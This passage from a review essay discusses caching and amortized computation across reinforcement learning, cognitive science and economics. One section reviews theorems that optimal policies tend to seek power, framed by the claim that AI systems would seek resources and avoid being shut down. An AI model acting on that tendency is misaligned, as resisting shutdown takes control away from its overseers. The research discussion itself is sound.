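Much of the research on what to cache concerns subgoals, intermediate states that an agent aims for on the way to something else. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, simulated a learner finding its way through a building with four rooms. Compared with having no routines, ready-made routines for reaching the doorways made it learn much faster, while routines for reaching the corners made it learn much more slowly.

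A routine for reaching the doorway helps on every trip out of the room, so the agent learns it once and uses it in many tasks. A routine for reaching a corner helps on few trips but still adds an option to try. Solway and colleagues score a set of routines by how likely an agent making its choices at random would be to produce the best solutions to all the tasks. Reuse raises the score because the agent has to get a shared routine right only once. They prove that the set with the highest score also minimizes the geometric mean of the number of attempts the agent needs to find a solution by trial and error.

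Four experiments tested whether people find such subgoals. In the first, 40 people learned which of ten places in a town were next to each other, without seeing a map. They then chose where to put a bus stop that they could ride to from anywhere. Every place had three neighbors, but two bottleneck places formed the only link between the halves of the town. Adjusted for chance, people chose these two first 4.4 times as often as the others. The next two experiments used a second town. When 10 people had to name places along a route, they tended to name the bottleneck first. Another 21 people were quicker to judge whether the bottleneck lay on a route than to judge other places. In the last experiment, 35 people worked on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Some problems had two equally short solutions. On these, 17 people more often took the solution that crossed fewer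 boundaries between the regions predicted by the theory, and 7 more often took the other.

Finding the best subgoals can be harder than the planning they are meant to save. In *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time*, Jinnai, Abel and colleagues (2018) studied a planner that repeatedly sweeps through all states, updating each state's value from its neighbors' values. They wanted to find the smallest set of stored routes that would let the planner finish within a given number of sweeps. A stored route from a state to the goal works like an exact cached value, because it makes that state's value correct in the first sweep, and the planner can then use that value to update the neighbors.

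This problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Jinnai and colleagues give faster approximations, but these still take more computation than solving the original task. Adding the best route and then the next best can miss the best pair, because in one of their examples the best single route starts from a state that the best pair doesn't use. On a grid with four rooms, the best starting points were close to the doorways, so looking for bottlenecks may be a good shortcut.

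People may use a shortcut of this kind. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, score a set of subgoals $Z$ by

$$V(Z) = \sum_{s,g} p(s,g)\,V_Z^g(s),$$

where $p(s,g)$ is the probability of having to get from $s$ to $g$, and $V_Z^g(s)$ is the value of the best route through the subgoals, counting both its length and the time spent searching for it as costs. The researchers compared theories on all 11,117 connected networks of eight places. They found that theories which agree on towns with an obvious bottleneck, like those in the earlier experiments, often disagree elsewhere.

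They then tested 806 people on 30 of these networks. Each person made 30 trips through one network and later answered questions about which places they would use as subgoals. Among theories that derive the best subgoals from an objective the agent is assumed to have, the one based on search time predicted the answers best. It did better than Solway and colleagues' theory and the account in Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020), *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, in which people infer clusters of places. Betweenness centrality, a simple measure of how often a place lies on the shortest routes between other places, did better still. The number of times people had visited a place predicted their answers less well than betweenness centrality or the search-time theory.

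The study has some limits as evidence about planning, including that its instructions suggested setting subgoals and that participants reported their own subgoals. When people had earlier made the same trip and several routes were equally short, the route they took passed through their reported subgoal 75% of the time, compared with the 71% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. It is also unclear how people would estimate betweenness, since calculating it exactly requires the shortest routes between all pairs of places.

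Subgoals help Correa and colleagues' planner even though it solves every task from scratch. With four actions per step, splitting a ten-step search into two five-step ones cuts the number of sequences from about a million to about 2,000. Caching a value has a different benefit. A doorway is a useful subgoal because many routes pass through it, but reaching it is worth nothing to someone already in the room with their goal. An agent can store a list of doorways and routines for reaching them, and still work out each time whether going to one is worthwhile.

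### States that are useful for most goals

Some states might be valuable so widely that a single cached number would serve. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that bears on this. They were examining the claim that intelligent AI systems would tend to seek resources and avoid being shut down, whatever their objectives. They define the power of a state, roughly, as the average value that an agent could obtain from it if it acted optimally, taken over many possible reward functions:

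$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function, $V_R^*$ is the best achievable value under it, and $\gamma$ is the discount rate. Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can instead move to either of two states and stay there, its starting state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random draws.

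The main theorems rest on symmetry. Suppose an agent will end up in one of four rooms, three of which need a key. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best room is locked, so fetching the key is optimal. Whenever the open room is best, swapping its reward with that of a locked room makes fetching the key optimal, so at least half of the assignments must favor the key. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds for any reward function and its rearrangements if one action's options include a copy of the other's and the environment meets certain further conditions. For most rearrangements, an agent that maximizes average reward will avoid a state it can never leave if it can reach several others where it could stay.

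Whether caching is worthwhile depends on how much is at stake as well as how often the key is the right choice. Suppose the agent always fetches the key and then takes the best locked room. In the 6 orders where the open room is best, it gets 3 instead of 4, so it loses 0.25 on average across all 24 orders. If deciding afresh takes computation equivalent to 0.3 units of reward, and caching takes 6, as before, caching becomes worthwhile after 120 uses. If the rewards were ten times larger and the computation stayed the same, the average loss would be 2.5 and caching would never be worthwhile, even though the key would still be optimal in 18 of the 24 orders.

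The action with the higher average value can be one that is usually not the best. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a case in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. This can happen if the first action keeps three destinations within reach, while the second leads more directly to two of them. An agent that cached the average values would always take the first action, though this might cause only a short delay.

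The theorems describe optimal policies, but an agent could follow an optimal policy without caching anything, by recalculating the key's value in every task. They also count every rearrangement of the rewards equally, whereas the tasks a real agent faces are not a random sample. So the theorems help to identify states whose value is likely to recur, but they don't show that an agent will cache that value. Whether limited computation would force a capable agent to cache it is a separate question.

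### What can be cached

The cached results discussed so far have mostly been single numbers, but an agent can store other things, which differ in how much of the connection between the means and the end they preserve. In the example of the key, the contents of the rooms could lose their worth, or someone could change the locks. The agent might learn of either change before it tries the key again.

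| What the agent stores | Example | Response if the rooms lose their worth | Response if the locks change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | fetching the key is worth 10 | none until relearned | none until relearned |
| Policy | fetch the key | none until relearned | none until relearned |
| Action sequence | open drawer, take key, try door | none until relearned | none until relearned |
| Plan with reasons | the same steps, with what each requires and achieves | immediate, if the agent checks the goal | immediate, if the agent checks the requirements |
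| Value for each goal | 10 if the goal is to enter the rooms, 0 otherwise | immediate, once the agent changes its goal | none until relearned |
| Predictive map | how often fetching the key leads to each room | immediate | none until relearned |

A single value, a policy and a bare action sequence all leave out the reason for fetching the key. A policy also leaves out how good the action is, so the agent can't use it to compare fetching the key with a new alternative.

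A stored plan can keep the reason for a result. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, by Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, describes how the robot-planning program STRIPS replaced the particular objects in a finished plan with variables and saved the generalized plan in a table. STRIPS could then reuse all or part of that plan in a new problem. Soar's chunks keep less. A chunk records a result and the facts it depended on, but not the steps between them. If one of those facts is that the key fits the lock, the chunk will stop applying once Soar registers that the key no longer fits.

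Storing a separate value for each goal can make caching worthwhile again in the case where a single value misled the agent half the time. Suppose the agent knows which kind of task it faces and keeps one value of the key for each kind. The two entries take 12 units of computation instead of 6, but the average loss falls back to 0.05, so the savings make up for the computation after 48 tasks. Both values still depend on the old locks and may be wrong for new ones.

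A predictive map, or successor representation, stores how often the agent can expect to visit each state in the future, with later visits counting for less. Writing $M(s,s')$ for the expected discounted visits to $s'$ when starting from $s$, the value of $s$ is

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} M(s,s')\,R(s').$$

Turner and colleagues use the same decomposition in their proofs. It separates where the agent will go from the rewards it will find there. Suppose the key opens two rooms worth 10 each, the agent visits them equally often, and its only alternative is an errand worth 8. Ignoring discounting, the key is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 10 = 10$. If the agent learns that one room is now empty, the same sum gives 5, so it runs the errand instead, without simulating any steps.

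With the key, the agent could go to the full room every time and get 10, but the map assumes that it will keep following its old policy. To discover the better policy, the agent has to relearn the map or plan. A map also takes much more memory than one value per state. For 1,000 states, it needs a million numbers instead of 1,000, so the agent must use it more times to justify caching it.

Predictive maps also complicate the devaluation test. A rat with a map connecting the lever to the food can stop pressing as soon as it learns the food is worthless, without planning. To distinguish this rat from one that plans, an experimenter would have to change where its actions lead without changing the value of the outcomes.

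## Errors from reusing past computations

A cached result can be wrong even if nothing in the world has changed, because the agent may reuse it for a question that differs from the one it answered. Much of the research on such errors concerns inference, which means working out how probable different hypotheses are given some observations. Instead of solving each inference problem from scratch, a system that uses amortized inference learns a mapping from questions to answers, or builds new answers from parts of old ones. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes this as doing computation up front in order to answer many later questions quickly. People seem to do something similar. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) gives the example of a picture of a dalmatian that most people can hardly make out at first but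 recognize instantly from then on.

### One function for many questions

Let $x$ be a question, $\lambda$ a possible answer and $L(\lambda,x)$ the size of the error. A system that treats each question separately looks for

$$\lambda^*(x) = \arg\min_\lambda L(\lambda,x).$$

An amortized system instead adjusts the settings $\phi$ of a single function $f_\phi$, to make the average error small over all the questions it meets:

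$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\bigl[L(f_\phi(x),x)\bigr]$$

Here $p(x)$ is how often each question comes up. The function can at best match the separate answers. Because the average counts common questions more heavily, a function can do well on average while making a large error on a rare question.

Suppose the agent with the key works in an office and a warehouse. Someone changes the locks on 10% of days at the office and 50% of days at the warehouse. At either place, a locksmith's van stands outside on 80% of the days when the locks change and on 20% of other days. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the locks have changed:

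| | Van outside | No van |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Warehouse | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The agent learns from worked solutions like these, but it can store only two answers, one for days with a van and one for days without. If nine in ten of its questions about van days concern the office and the rest concern the warehouse, the van-day answer that minimizes average squared error is $0.9 \times 0.31 + 0.1 \times 0.80$, or about 0.36. This is 0.05 too high for the office but 0.44 too low for the warehouse.

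This error comes from limited capacity, so more practice will not remove it. An agent making this error would give the same answer to questions that need different answers, however experienced it is.

An agent with enough memory to store all four answers could still make errors if it has met some questions more often than others. Suppose each answer starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way to the correct one whenever its question comes up. After 18 questions about the office and 2 about the warehouse, all on van days, the agent's answers are 0.34 and 0.56. The warehouse answer is still 0.24 below the correct value of 0.80. Twenty more questions about the warehouse would reduce that error to 0.03.

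Errors can also carry over from one question to the next. Suppose an agent starts from its previous answer and moves only halfway to the correct one. If it has just answered 0.31 for the office, it will answer about 0.55 for the warehouse. An experimenter could detect this by changing the order of the questions, which would not affect an agent that looked up fixed, learned answers.

### Carry-over in people's judgments

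Gershman and Goodman looked for carry-over in 146 people, who had to guess which military officers had taken a bribe and defected. An officer would defect with probability 0.7 if their superior had defected and 0.3 if their superior was loyal. The simple question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what two subordinates had done. The harder question was about the general, given what the same two subordinates and another middle-ranking officer had done. Half of the people saw the simple question first, and the rest saw the harder one first.

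If people reuse an answer, they should also reuse any error in it. To test this, the researchers put each person's answer to the simple question into Bayes' rule to predict that person's answer to the harder one. The predictions correlated with the actual answers when the simple question came first ($r = 0.28$), but not when it came second ($r = -0.11$, not significantly different from zero). The effect was small, accounting for about 8% of the variation. In a second experiment with quick yes-or-no answers, people were faster on the harder question, relative to a control question with the same structure, if they had already answered the simple one.

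Anchoring probably doesn't explain the correlation. People who anchor start from a recent number and adjust it too little, so their successive answers resemble each other even when the questions are unrelated. But in the group that saw the simple question first, answers to the control question, which came immediately afterward, showed no such correlation.

In *Amortized Hypothesis Generation*, Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) studied questions that require people to think of possibilities for themselves. They told 84 people that a photo contained a certain object, such as a table, and asked how likely it was to contain another object beginning with C. The question included typical examples (a chair, a computer, a curtain) for some people, odd ones (a cannon, a cow, a canoe) for others, and none for the rest. Everyone then judged the probability of an object beginning with C or R, with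 no examples.

Typical examples raised the first estimate and odd ones lowered it. In the researchers' model, people call objects to mind one after another, starting from the examples. Someone who starts from "chair" tends to stay with likely objects that begin with C, while someone who starts from "canoe" soon drifts to a more likely object that doesn't begin with C, such as a toothbrush. The odd examples also lowered the second estimate, although the second question was the same for everyone. The typical examples did not reliably raise it in this experiment, but they did in a second one with 80 people.

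The second experiment also included pairs of questions with no letter in common, where the first answer could not help with the second. The correlation between the two answers was 0.15 for these pairs and 0.41 for pairs that shared a letter. The comparison is needed because some carry-over occurs even when there is nothing to reuse. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* describes many experiments in which people respond faster to a repeated stimulus, even when each stimulus is independent of the one before.

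People might reuse either the objects they had thought of or only the resulting estimate. To test this, the researchers had people remember a string of digits during one of the two questions, assuming this would limit how many objects they could think of. Remembering digits during the first question should weaken the carry-over if people reuse the objects, because they have fewer to reuse, but strengthen it if they reuse the estimate, because an estimate based on few objects depends more on the examples. The carry-over was larger when people remembered digits during the first question (effect size 0.8) than during the second (0.56), which favors reuse of the estimate. People also remembered digits better during the second question if they could reuse their first answer, as expected if reuse saves effort. Dasgupta's *Précis for Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and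 machines* draws the same conclusion from three experiments, in a thesis chapter based on this paper and a longer one from 2018.

Noisy sampling is a rival explanation for many errors in probability judgment. *The Bayesian Sampler* proposes that people estimate probabilities from mental samples, which can make their judgments inconsistent even when they reuse no earlier computation. Sampling could explain why the examples distort the first estimate, but not why the same distortion appears in the second. In Dasgupta and colleagues' theory, sampling produces the error and reuse carries it into later estimates.

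### Learning to over-react or under-react to evidence

People sometimes give too little weight to base rates and sometimes too little to new evidence. Dasgupta, Schulz, Tenenbaum and Gershman (2020) proposed that both errors come from a learned mapping with limited capacity. According to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2023), the 2020 study used a neural network trained on probability problems, with a limited number of hidden units, the internal variables between its input and output. With just one hidden unit, the network reproduced both errors. According to Dasgupta's summary, which error appears depends on the questions the system has learned from.

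Suppose the agent with room for two answers faces all four kinds of question equally often. It could store one answer for each state of the van or one for each building. Its average squared error is 0.034 if it stores answers by van and 0.055 if it stores them by building, so it does better to ignore the building, and with it the base rate. When it sees a van at the office, it then answers 0.55 instead of 0.31, so it over-reacts to the evidence.

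If the van is a weaker clue, present on 60% of the days when the locks change and 40% of other days, relying on the van gives an error of 0.040 and relying on the building gives 0.006. The same agent should then ignore the van, and so under-react to the evidence.

*A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference* shows that approximate inference can produce a confirmation bias whose strength depends on the task, even without a mapping learned from earlier questions. A bias that varies between tasks is therefore not enough to show that people reuse such a mapping. A better test keeps the task the same and changes the earlier questions. Dasgupta reports such an experiment, in which people's reactions to base rates and evidence depended on the questions they had seen before. But this could also happen without reuse, because people who have seen many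 weak clues may reasonably distrust the next one even if they work out every answer afresh.

### The amortization gap

Machine-learning researchers can measure the error from amortization directly, by solving the same problem separately and comparing the results. Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, did so for networks that generate images from a small set of hidden variables. Such a system includes an encoder, a network that takes an image and outputs a probability distribution $q$ over the hidden variables that might have produced it. Let $\mathcal{L}[q]$ be a score for this distribution that can't exceed $\log p(x)$, the log probability of the image. The shortfall splits into two parts:

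$$\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q] = \underbrace{\log p(x) - \mathcal{L}[q^*]}_{\text{approximation gap}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}[q^*] - \mathcal{L}[q]}_{\text{amortization gap}}$$

Here $q^*$ is the best distribution of the permitted form for that particular image. The approximation gap arises because the permitted form, usually a simple bell curve, may not fit the true answer. The amortization gap is the additional loss from using one encoder for every image. With the simple form, the gaps on training images, in natural-log units, were:

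| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Clothing | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Simplified color photographs | 14.75 | 37.47 |

On the more difficult images, most of the loss came from amortization. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap for images of clothing from 4.22 to 3.09, but larger encoders also overfitted, which made them less accurate on new images. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues for restricting the encoder's capacity for this reason.

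Extra capacity doesn't help a function that lacks a relevant input. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) prove that one function can match the results of fitting each observation separately in a broad class of simple models, but not in general. Two identical observations may need different answers because of what came before or after them, but a function that takes only the observation must give both the same answer. Sometimes adding a neighboring observation as an input solves the problem. In other models, such as hidden Markov models, where each hidden state depends on the previous one, they show that the function can still fall short of separate fitting even with more inputs.

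*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (Bayer, Soelch and colleagues, 2021) calls the loss from a missing input the conditioning gap. It also shows that the usual training objective can make the shared answer overconfident. Suppose the correct answer is one of two equally likely bell curves of the same width, depending on a fact the function does not receive. The best shared answer under this objective is a third curve, just as narrow, centered halfway between them. If the two curves are far apart, the third gives almost no probability to the truth in either case. A cache with this fault would have low variance, so under the variance rule an agent would rely on it when it should plan.

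### Correcting fast answers with more computation

A system can also use the learned mapping for a first answer and then improve it for the current case. One method, importance sampling, draws possible answers from the mapping's output and gives more weight to those that are more probable under the full model. In the warehouse example, applying the full model corrects the learned 0.36 to 0.80.

*Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that uses extra computation only where a check suggests a trained network's fast answer may be wrong. The system first tests whether a dataset looks unlike the ones the network trained on. If it does, the system tries importance sampling, and if that fails a separate test, it runs a slow, reliable sampling method. On 8,526 datasets of mouse behavior, the system accepted the fast answer for 7,213, corrected 1,215 by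 importance sampling and settled 69 with the slow method, leaving 29 unresolved. This took 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 2,217 minutes to run the slow method on every dataset.

This is a way to choose between cached answers and fresh computation, and it depends on how good the check is. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset can resemble the training data and still get a poor answer. Across their four problems, the fast answers that passed the check were usually good but less accurate than the corrected ones. In two of the problems, even rejected answers were useful because they gave the slow method a better starting point than a random one.

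Several more recent systems also become more accurate with extra computation. *PriorGuide* (2025) reports that its answers generally improve with more computation at the time of use. Ko and Domke (2026), in *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference*, trained one network to handle many statistical models and found that importance sampling could improve its answers further. In *ELPAC* (2026), a network estimates each patient's stage in a single pass, and further optimization on that patient's data improved accuracy at every number of steps tested.

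More computation does not help if it keeps reusing the same faulty computations. The system in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) repeatedly applies learned updates without checking them against the full model, so errors in those updates can bias the result however long it runs.

### What applies to cached action values

A function that maps situations to action values amortizes planning in much the same way, as when a chess network learns to predict a search engine's evaluations. Such a function can be wrong because it has too little capacity, because it was trained on too few examples of a situation, or because it lacks a relevant input. The agent that kept one value of the key for every kind of task lacked the kind of task as an input, so more practice would not have helped.

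But agents usually learn cached action values from rewards rather than from worked solutions, so these values can also be out of date or inherit errors from one another. The agent's choices also determine what it learns about. If it undervalues an action, it may stop taking that action and never discover the mistake, whereas people in the experiments on probability judgment had to answer whatever question came next. Those experiments also tested whether people reuse an answer they gave a few minutes earlier, so they provide little evidence about values learned over hundreds of trials.

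The devaluation test detects values that are out of date. To detect errors from amortization, an experimenter can keep the environment unchanged, check that the agent knows the relevant facts about both common and rare situations, and then compare its choices in the two. A planner with an accurate model should choose well in both, while an agent with an unevenly trained cache should do worse in the rare ones.

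A learned mapping can also adapt to change if it has the right inputs. Binz and colleagues describe a neural network that Wang and colleagues trained in 2016 by a purely model-free method. In a task with common and rare transitions, the network's choices still followed the pattern expected of a planner. Training can do much of the computation before the moment of choice, so an agent that responds sensibly to its latest experience may not be simulating any consequences when it acts.

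## Costly attention and sticky decision rules in economics

Economists have long tried to explain why people and firms respond slowly to news, as when a shop keeps its old price after its costs have changed. Many models assume that changing course is costly. *Implications of rational inattention* (Sims, 2003) proposed instead that people can take in only a limited amount of information, and showed that this limit can act much like a cost of adjustment. In the resulting theory, called rational inattention, an agent chooses what to pay attention to and how closely. An agent that pays little attention mostly repeats its usual action, so it can look like an agent that relies on cached values.

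### Putting a price on information

The theory measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and measures the uncertainty of a belief by its entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability of possibility $k$. If two possibilities are equally likely, the entropy is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A clue that leaves the agent 90% sure reduces this to 0.33, so it provides about 0.37 units of information. Going from 90% sure to certain takes the other 0.33, nearly as much as going from 50% to 90%. Mutual information is the average reduction in entropy, and the theory subtracts $\lambda$ from the agent's expected utility for each unit of it.

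The agent may buy any kind of clue it likes. Buying two different clues that lead to the same action would be wasteful, so the only information worth paying for is what shows up in the agent's choices. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, use this to write the cost in terms of actions alone:

$$\text{cost} = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_a P(a\mid x)\,\log\frac{P(a\mid x)}{P_0(a)}\Bigr]$$

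Here $P(a\mid x)$ is the probability of action $a$ in situation $x$. Its default probability, $P_0(a)$, is the average over all situations. The agent therefore pays for letting its choice depend on the situation. If $u(a,x)$ is the payoff of the action, the best trade-off between payoff and cost is

$$P(a\mid x) = \frac{P_0(a)\,e^{u(a,x)/\lambda}}{\sum_{b} P_0(b)\,e^{u(b,x)/\lambda}}.$$

Suppose an agent takes its usual route with a default probability of 0.9, and today the other route is better by 2. If the attention penalty $\lambda$ is 1, the agent still takes the usual route 55% of the time, because $0.9/(0.9 + 0.1e^2) = 0.55$. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it does so only 14% of the time. The default works like a bonus of $\lambda\log(0.9/0.1)$ for the usual route, which is 2.2 when $\lambda = 1$ and 1.1 when $\lambda = 0.5$.

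### How the agent sets its default

That example holds the default fixed, but the agent also chooses the default, given what it knows before paying attention. Suppose the usual route is better by 2 on a fraction $g$ of days and worse by 2 on the rest. Writing $E$ for $e^{2/\lambda}$, Matějka and McKay's conditions give a best default probability for the usual route of

$$P_0 = \frac{gE - (1-g)}{E-1},$$

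or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. When $g$ is 0.805, a default of 0.9 is best at a price of 1, but not at other prices:

| Price of information | Usual route taken on its bad days, default fixed at 0.9 | Best default | Usual route taken on its bad days, best default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.82 | 8% |
| 1 | 55% | 0.90 | 55% |
| 2 | 77% | 1 | 100% |

Once the price exceeds about 1.4, the agent stops checking and always takes the usual route. Multiplying every payoff by some number has the same effect as dividing the price by that number, so the agent would start checking again if the payoffs were large enough. In Keramati and colleagues' model, raising all the rewards together would not make the agent start checking again, because its time would also become more valuable.

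The default also depends on which other actions are available. In one of Matějka and McKay's examples, action A yields 0 in a common situation and 1 in a rare one, while B always yields 1/2. If the rare situation is rare enough, the agent takes B without checking which situation it is in. Adding an action C that yields a large gain in the common situation and an equally large loss in the rare one gives the agent a reason to check. If it finds that it is in the rare situation, it may take A, so A becomes more likely than it was without C. Cached values would not produce this effect, since the stored value of A stays the same when C is added.

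*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the field, points out that rationally inattentive agents often consider only a few actions even when they could choose from a continuous range. A shop that could set any price might alternate between a regular price and a sale price. The review also notes that most models of costly information imply that people respond more when the stakes are higher, but the exact formula for choice probabilities depends on measuring information by entropy.

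### Why past choices persist

*Rational Inattention Dynamics* (Steiner, Stewart and Matějka, 2016) extends the rule to repeated choices. The default can depend on the agent's earlier actions, but not directly on the current state of the world, which the agent can learn about only at a cost. The agent behaves as if each action carried an extra cost of $-\lambda\log P_0(a\mid\text{past actions})$, where $\lambda$ is the price of information. If the agent switches 10% of the time and $\lambda = 1$, this extra cost is 2.3 for switching and 0.1 for repeating.

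In their simplest example, an agent guesses which of two equally likely states the world is in, then guesses again after the state may have changed. Each correct guess earns 1, and information has a price of 1. If the state changes with probability 0.1, the agent buys enough information before the first guess to get it right 86% of the time. Repeating that guess would then be right 79% of the time. At this price, more information is worth buying only if the agent is less than about 73% sure, so it buys none and repeats its first guess.

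Steiner and colleagues find that the agent never switches if the probability of a change is below about 0.16. The same agent would switch half the time if the two states were unrelated, so a dislike of switching does not explain its behavior. Its accuracy also falls from the first guess to the second, whereas an agent that received free clues of equal quality before each guess would do better the second time.

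Feedback that takes no effort to obtain can even make the agent less accurate. If its rewards will soon reveal the state, the agent has less reason to work for information that would also help with later choices. In a version of the model with many periods, Steiner and colleagues calculate that the agent's action matches the state less often as its rewards become more informative. The agent is still no worse off overall, because it puts less effort into attention.

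The paper reinterprets two earlier studies, though it does not fit the theory to data. In one, John Rust estimated how a bus company weighs the price of a new engine against the risk of a breakdown. If engines become more expensive, an inattentive company replaces fewer of them and also checks less often whether one needs replacing. A forecast that treats the company's reluctance as a fixed cost would therefore underestimate its response to the price increase. The other study estimated surprisingly large costs of moving house for work. Some of that apparent cost may come from not knowing wages elsewhere, in which case a subsidy for moving would have a larger effect than the study predicted.

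In *Control costs, rational inattention, and retail price dynamics*, Costain, Nakov and Rodari (2021) adapt Steiner and colleagues' results to shops that set regular and sale prices, and calibrate an approximate version of the model to records from retail stores.

### Agents that are unsure of their own best policy

In models of rational inattention, agents know the best action for every situation but are uncertain which situation they are in. In *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, Ilut and Valchev instead model an agent that sees its situation $y$ perfectly but does not know the best action, $c^*(y)$. Thinking gives the agent a noisy estimate of that action, which it stores along with the situation. When a new situation arises, the agent starts from its stored estimates and gives more weight to those from similar situations.

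Let $\hat\sigma^2$ be the variance of this starting estimate and $\kappa$ the cost of thinking. The agent thinks only if $\hat\sigma^2 > \kappa$, and then just enough to bring the variance down to $\kappa$. The weight it puts on the new thinking is

$$\max\Bigl(1 - \frac{\kappa}{\hat\sigma^2},\,0\Bigr).$$

In Ilut and Valchev's calibration, the variance is 0.77 before any thinking and $\kappa$ is 0.48, so the agent gives its first conclusion a weight of 38% and its prior guess a weight of 62%. If the same situation recurs, the variance is already 0.48, so the agent doesn't think. In a situation 5 units away, the variance is about 0.69, and the agent gives new thinking a weight of 30%.

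In Ilut and Valchev's model, the agent reuses the results of earlier reasoning, which resembles caching and, even more closely, amortization. But unlike a cached value, a stored conclusion does not change when rewards are disappointing. Ilut and Valchev leave out learning from rewards because, they argue, the reward at one moment is little evidence of a policy's long-run worth.

A mistaken policy can then last indefinitely if it keeps the agent in familiar situations. Suppose a household overestimates how much it should spend when its savings are low. Its wealth drifts down to the borrowing limit and stays there. Nothing about its situation is new, so it never reconsiders. In the simulated economy, 71% of households are in a trap of this kind, and a trapped household has a 0.8% chance of leaving each year.

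Ilut and Valchev compare the simulation with published estimates for US households. They chose the cost of thinking so that the richest fifth of households would spend 15% of any extra income, as in the data, so that match is no evidence for the theory. Other results are more informative:

| | Data | Costly thinking | Best policy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with under two months' income in assets | 23% | 22% | 0.7% |
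| Average share of extra income spent | 20–60% | 30% | 5% |
| Fall in spending when temporary income ends | 10.7% | 9.8% | 0.01% |

The model matches facts about household spending and saving much better than one in which households know the best policy. But the comparison doesn't measure when households stop to think, and they could save too little for other reasons, such as impatience.

### Learned values at the end of a plan

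Woodford (2018), in *Monetary Policy Analysis When Planning Horizons Are Finite*, models households on programs that play chess and Go. The slides for Woodford's talk *Finite Planning Horizons* (2018) give the household's problem, which in simplified form is to choose its spending $c$ over the next $k$ periods to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=0}^{k}\beta^{j}\,u(c_{t+j}) + \beta^{k+1}\,v(b_{t+k+1})\Bigr].$$

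Here $u$ is the benefit from spending, $\beta$ is a discount factor, and $v$ is a value function, learned from experience, for the wealth $b$ left at the end of the plan. The function $v$ is a cached value in the full sense, and the agent uses it where planning stops, as people seem to do in Keramati and colleagues' three-stage task.

In the 2020 version of *Finite Planning Horizons*, Woodford explains why a household would use both a learned value function and planning. The value function takes little effort to apply, but it is practical to learn only for coarse descriptions of a situation. Planning can use fine details, but the effort it takes grows very rapidly as the household looks further ahead.

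Combining short-horizon planning with cached values matters most when policy changes in an unfamiliar way. Suppose a central bank promises to hold interest rates low for three years, and a household plans one year ahead. The household takes account of the first year of the promise, but values its savings at the end of that year as if policy were normal. Standard theory can imply that a long commitment to a low rate will lower inflation. Woodford argues that this prediction depends on assuming fully rational expectations in circumstances where they are unlikely. His argument is theoretical and doesn't test whether households plan this way.

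### Habits that depend on reliable rewards

Peter Landry, Ryan Webb and Colin Camerer's "neural autopilot" model of habit is closer to psychological theories of arbitration. Its main hypothesis, which Camerer and Li describe in *Neural autopilot and context-sensitivity of habits*, is that a familiar context triggers a habit when the reward from the habitual action is reliable. In *A Neurally-Inspired Model of Habit and its Empirical Implications*, Camerer writes that habits form as reward prediction errors shrink towards zero, and that planning takes over when their average size exceeds a threshold.

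For example, suppose a shopper always buys the same brand and counts its price as part of the reward. The shopper's average error moves halfway to each new error, and the threshold for reconsidering is 1. If the brand's price suddenly rises by the equivalent of 3 units of reward, the average error rises to 1.5 and the shopper reconsiders. If a rival brand becomes cheaper by the same amount, the habit continues because the usual purchase is still as good as expected. The habit also continues if the usual brand's price rises by 3 in six equal steps and the shopper's expectations move halfway to each new price, because no single error reaches 1.

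Economists more often explain habits by assuming that past consumption makes people enjoy a product more. That doesn't explain why a shopper would overlook a rival's price cut. *A Neuro-Autopilot Theory of Habit* (Webb, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) tests the autopilot model on data about canned tuna purchases. Groceries suit such a test because people buy them often and prices change frequently, but purchases alone don't show whether a shopper ignored a rival's price or saw it and preferred the usual brand.

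### Policy compression

Psychologists have arrived at Matějka and McKay's formula from another direction. In policy compression, which Lucy Lai and Samuel Gershman set out in 2021, the limit is on how much information about the current state an agent's policy can use. The best policy under this limit is

$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto P(a)\,e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

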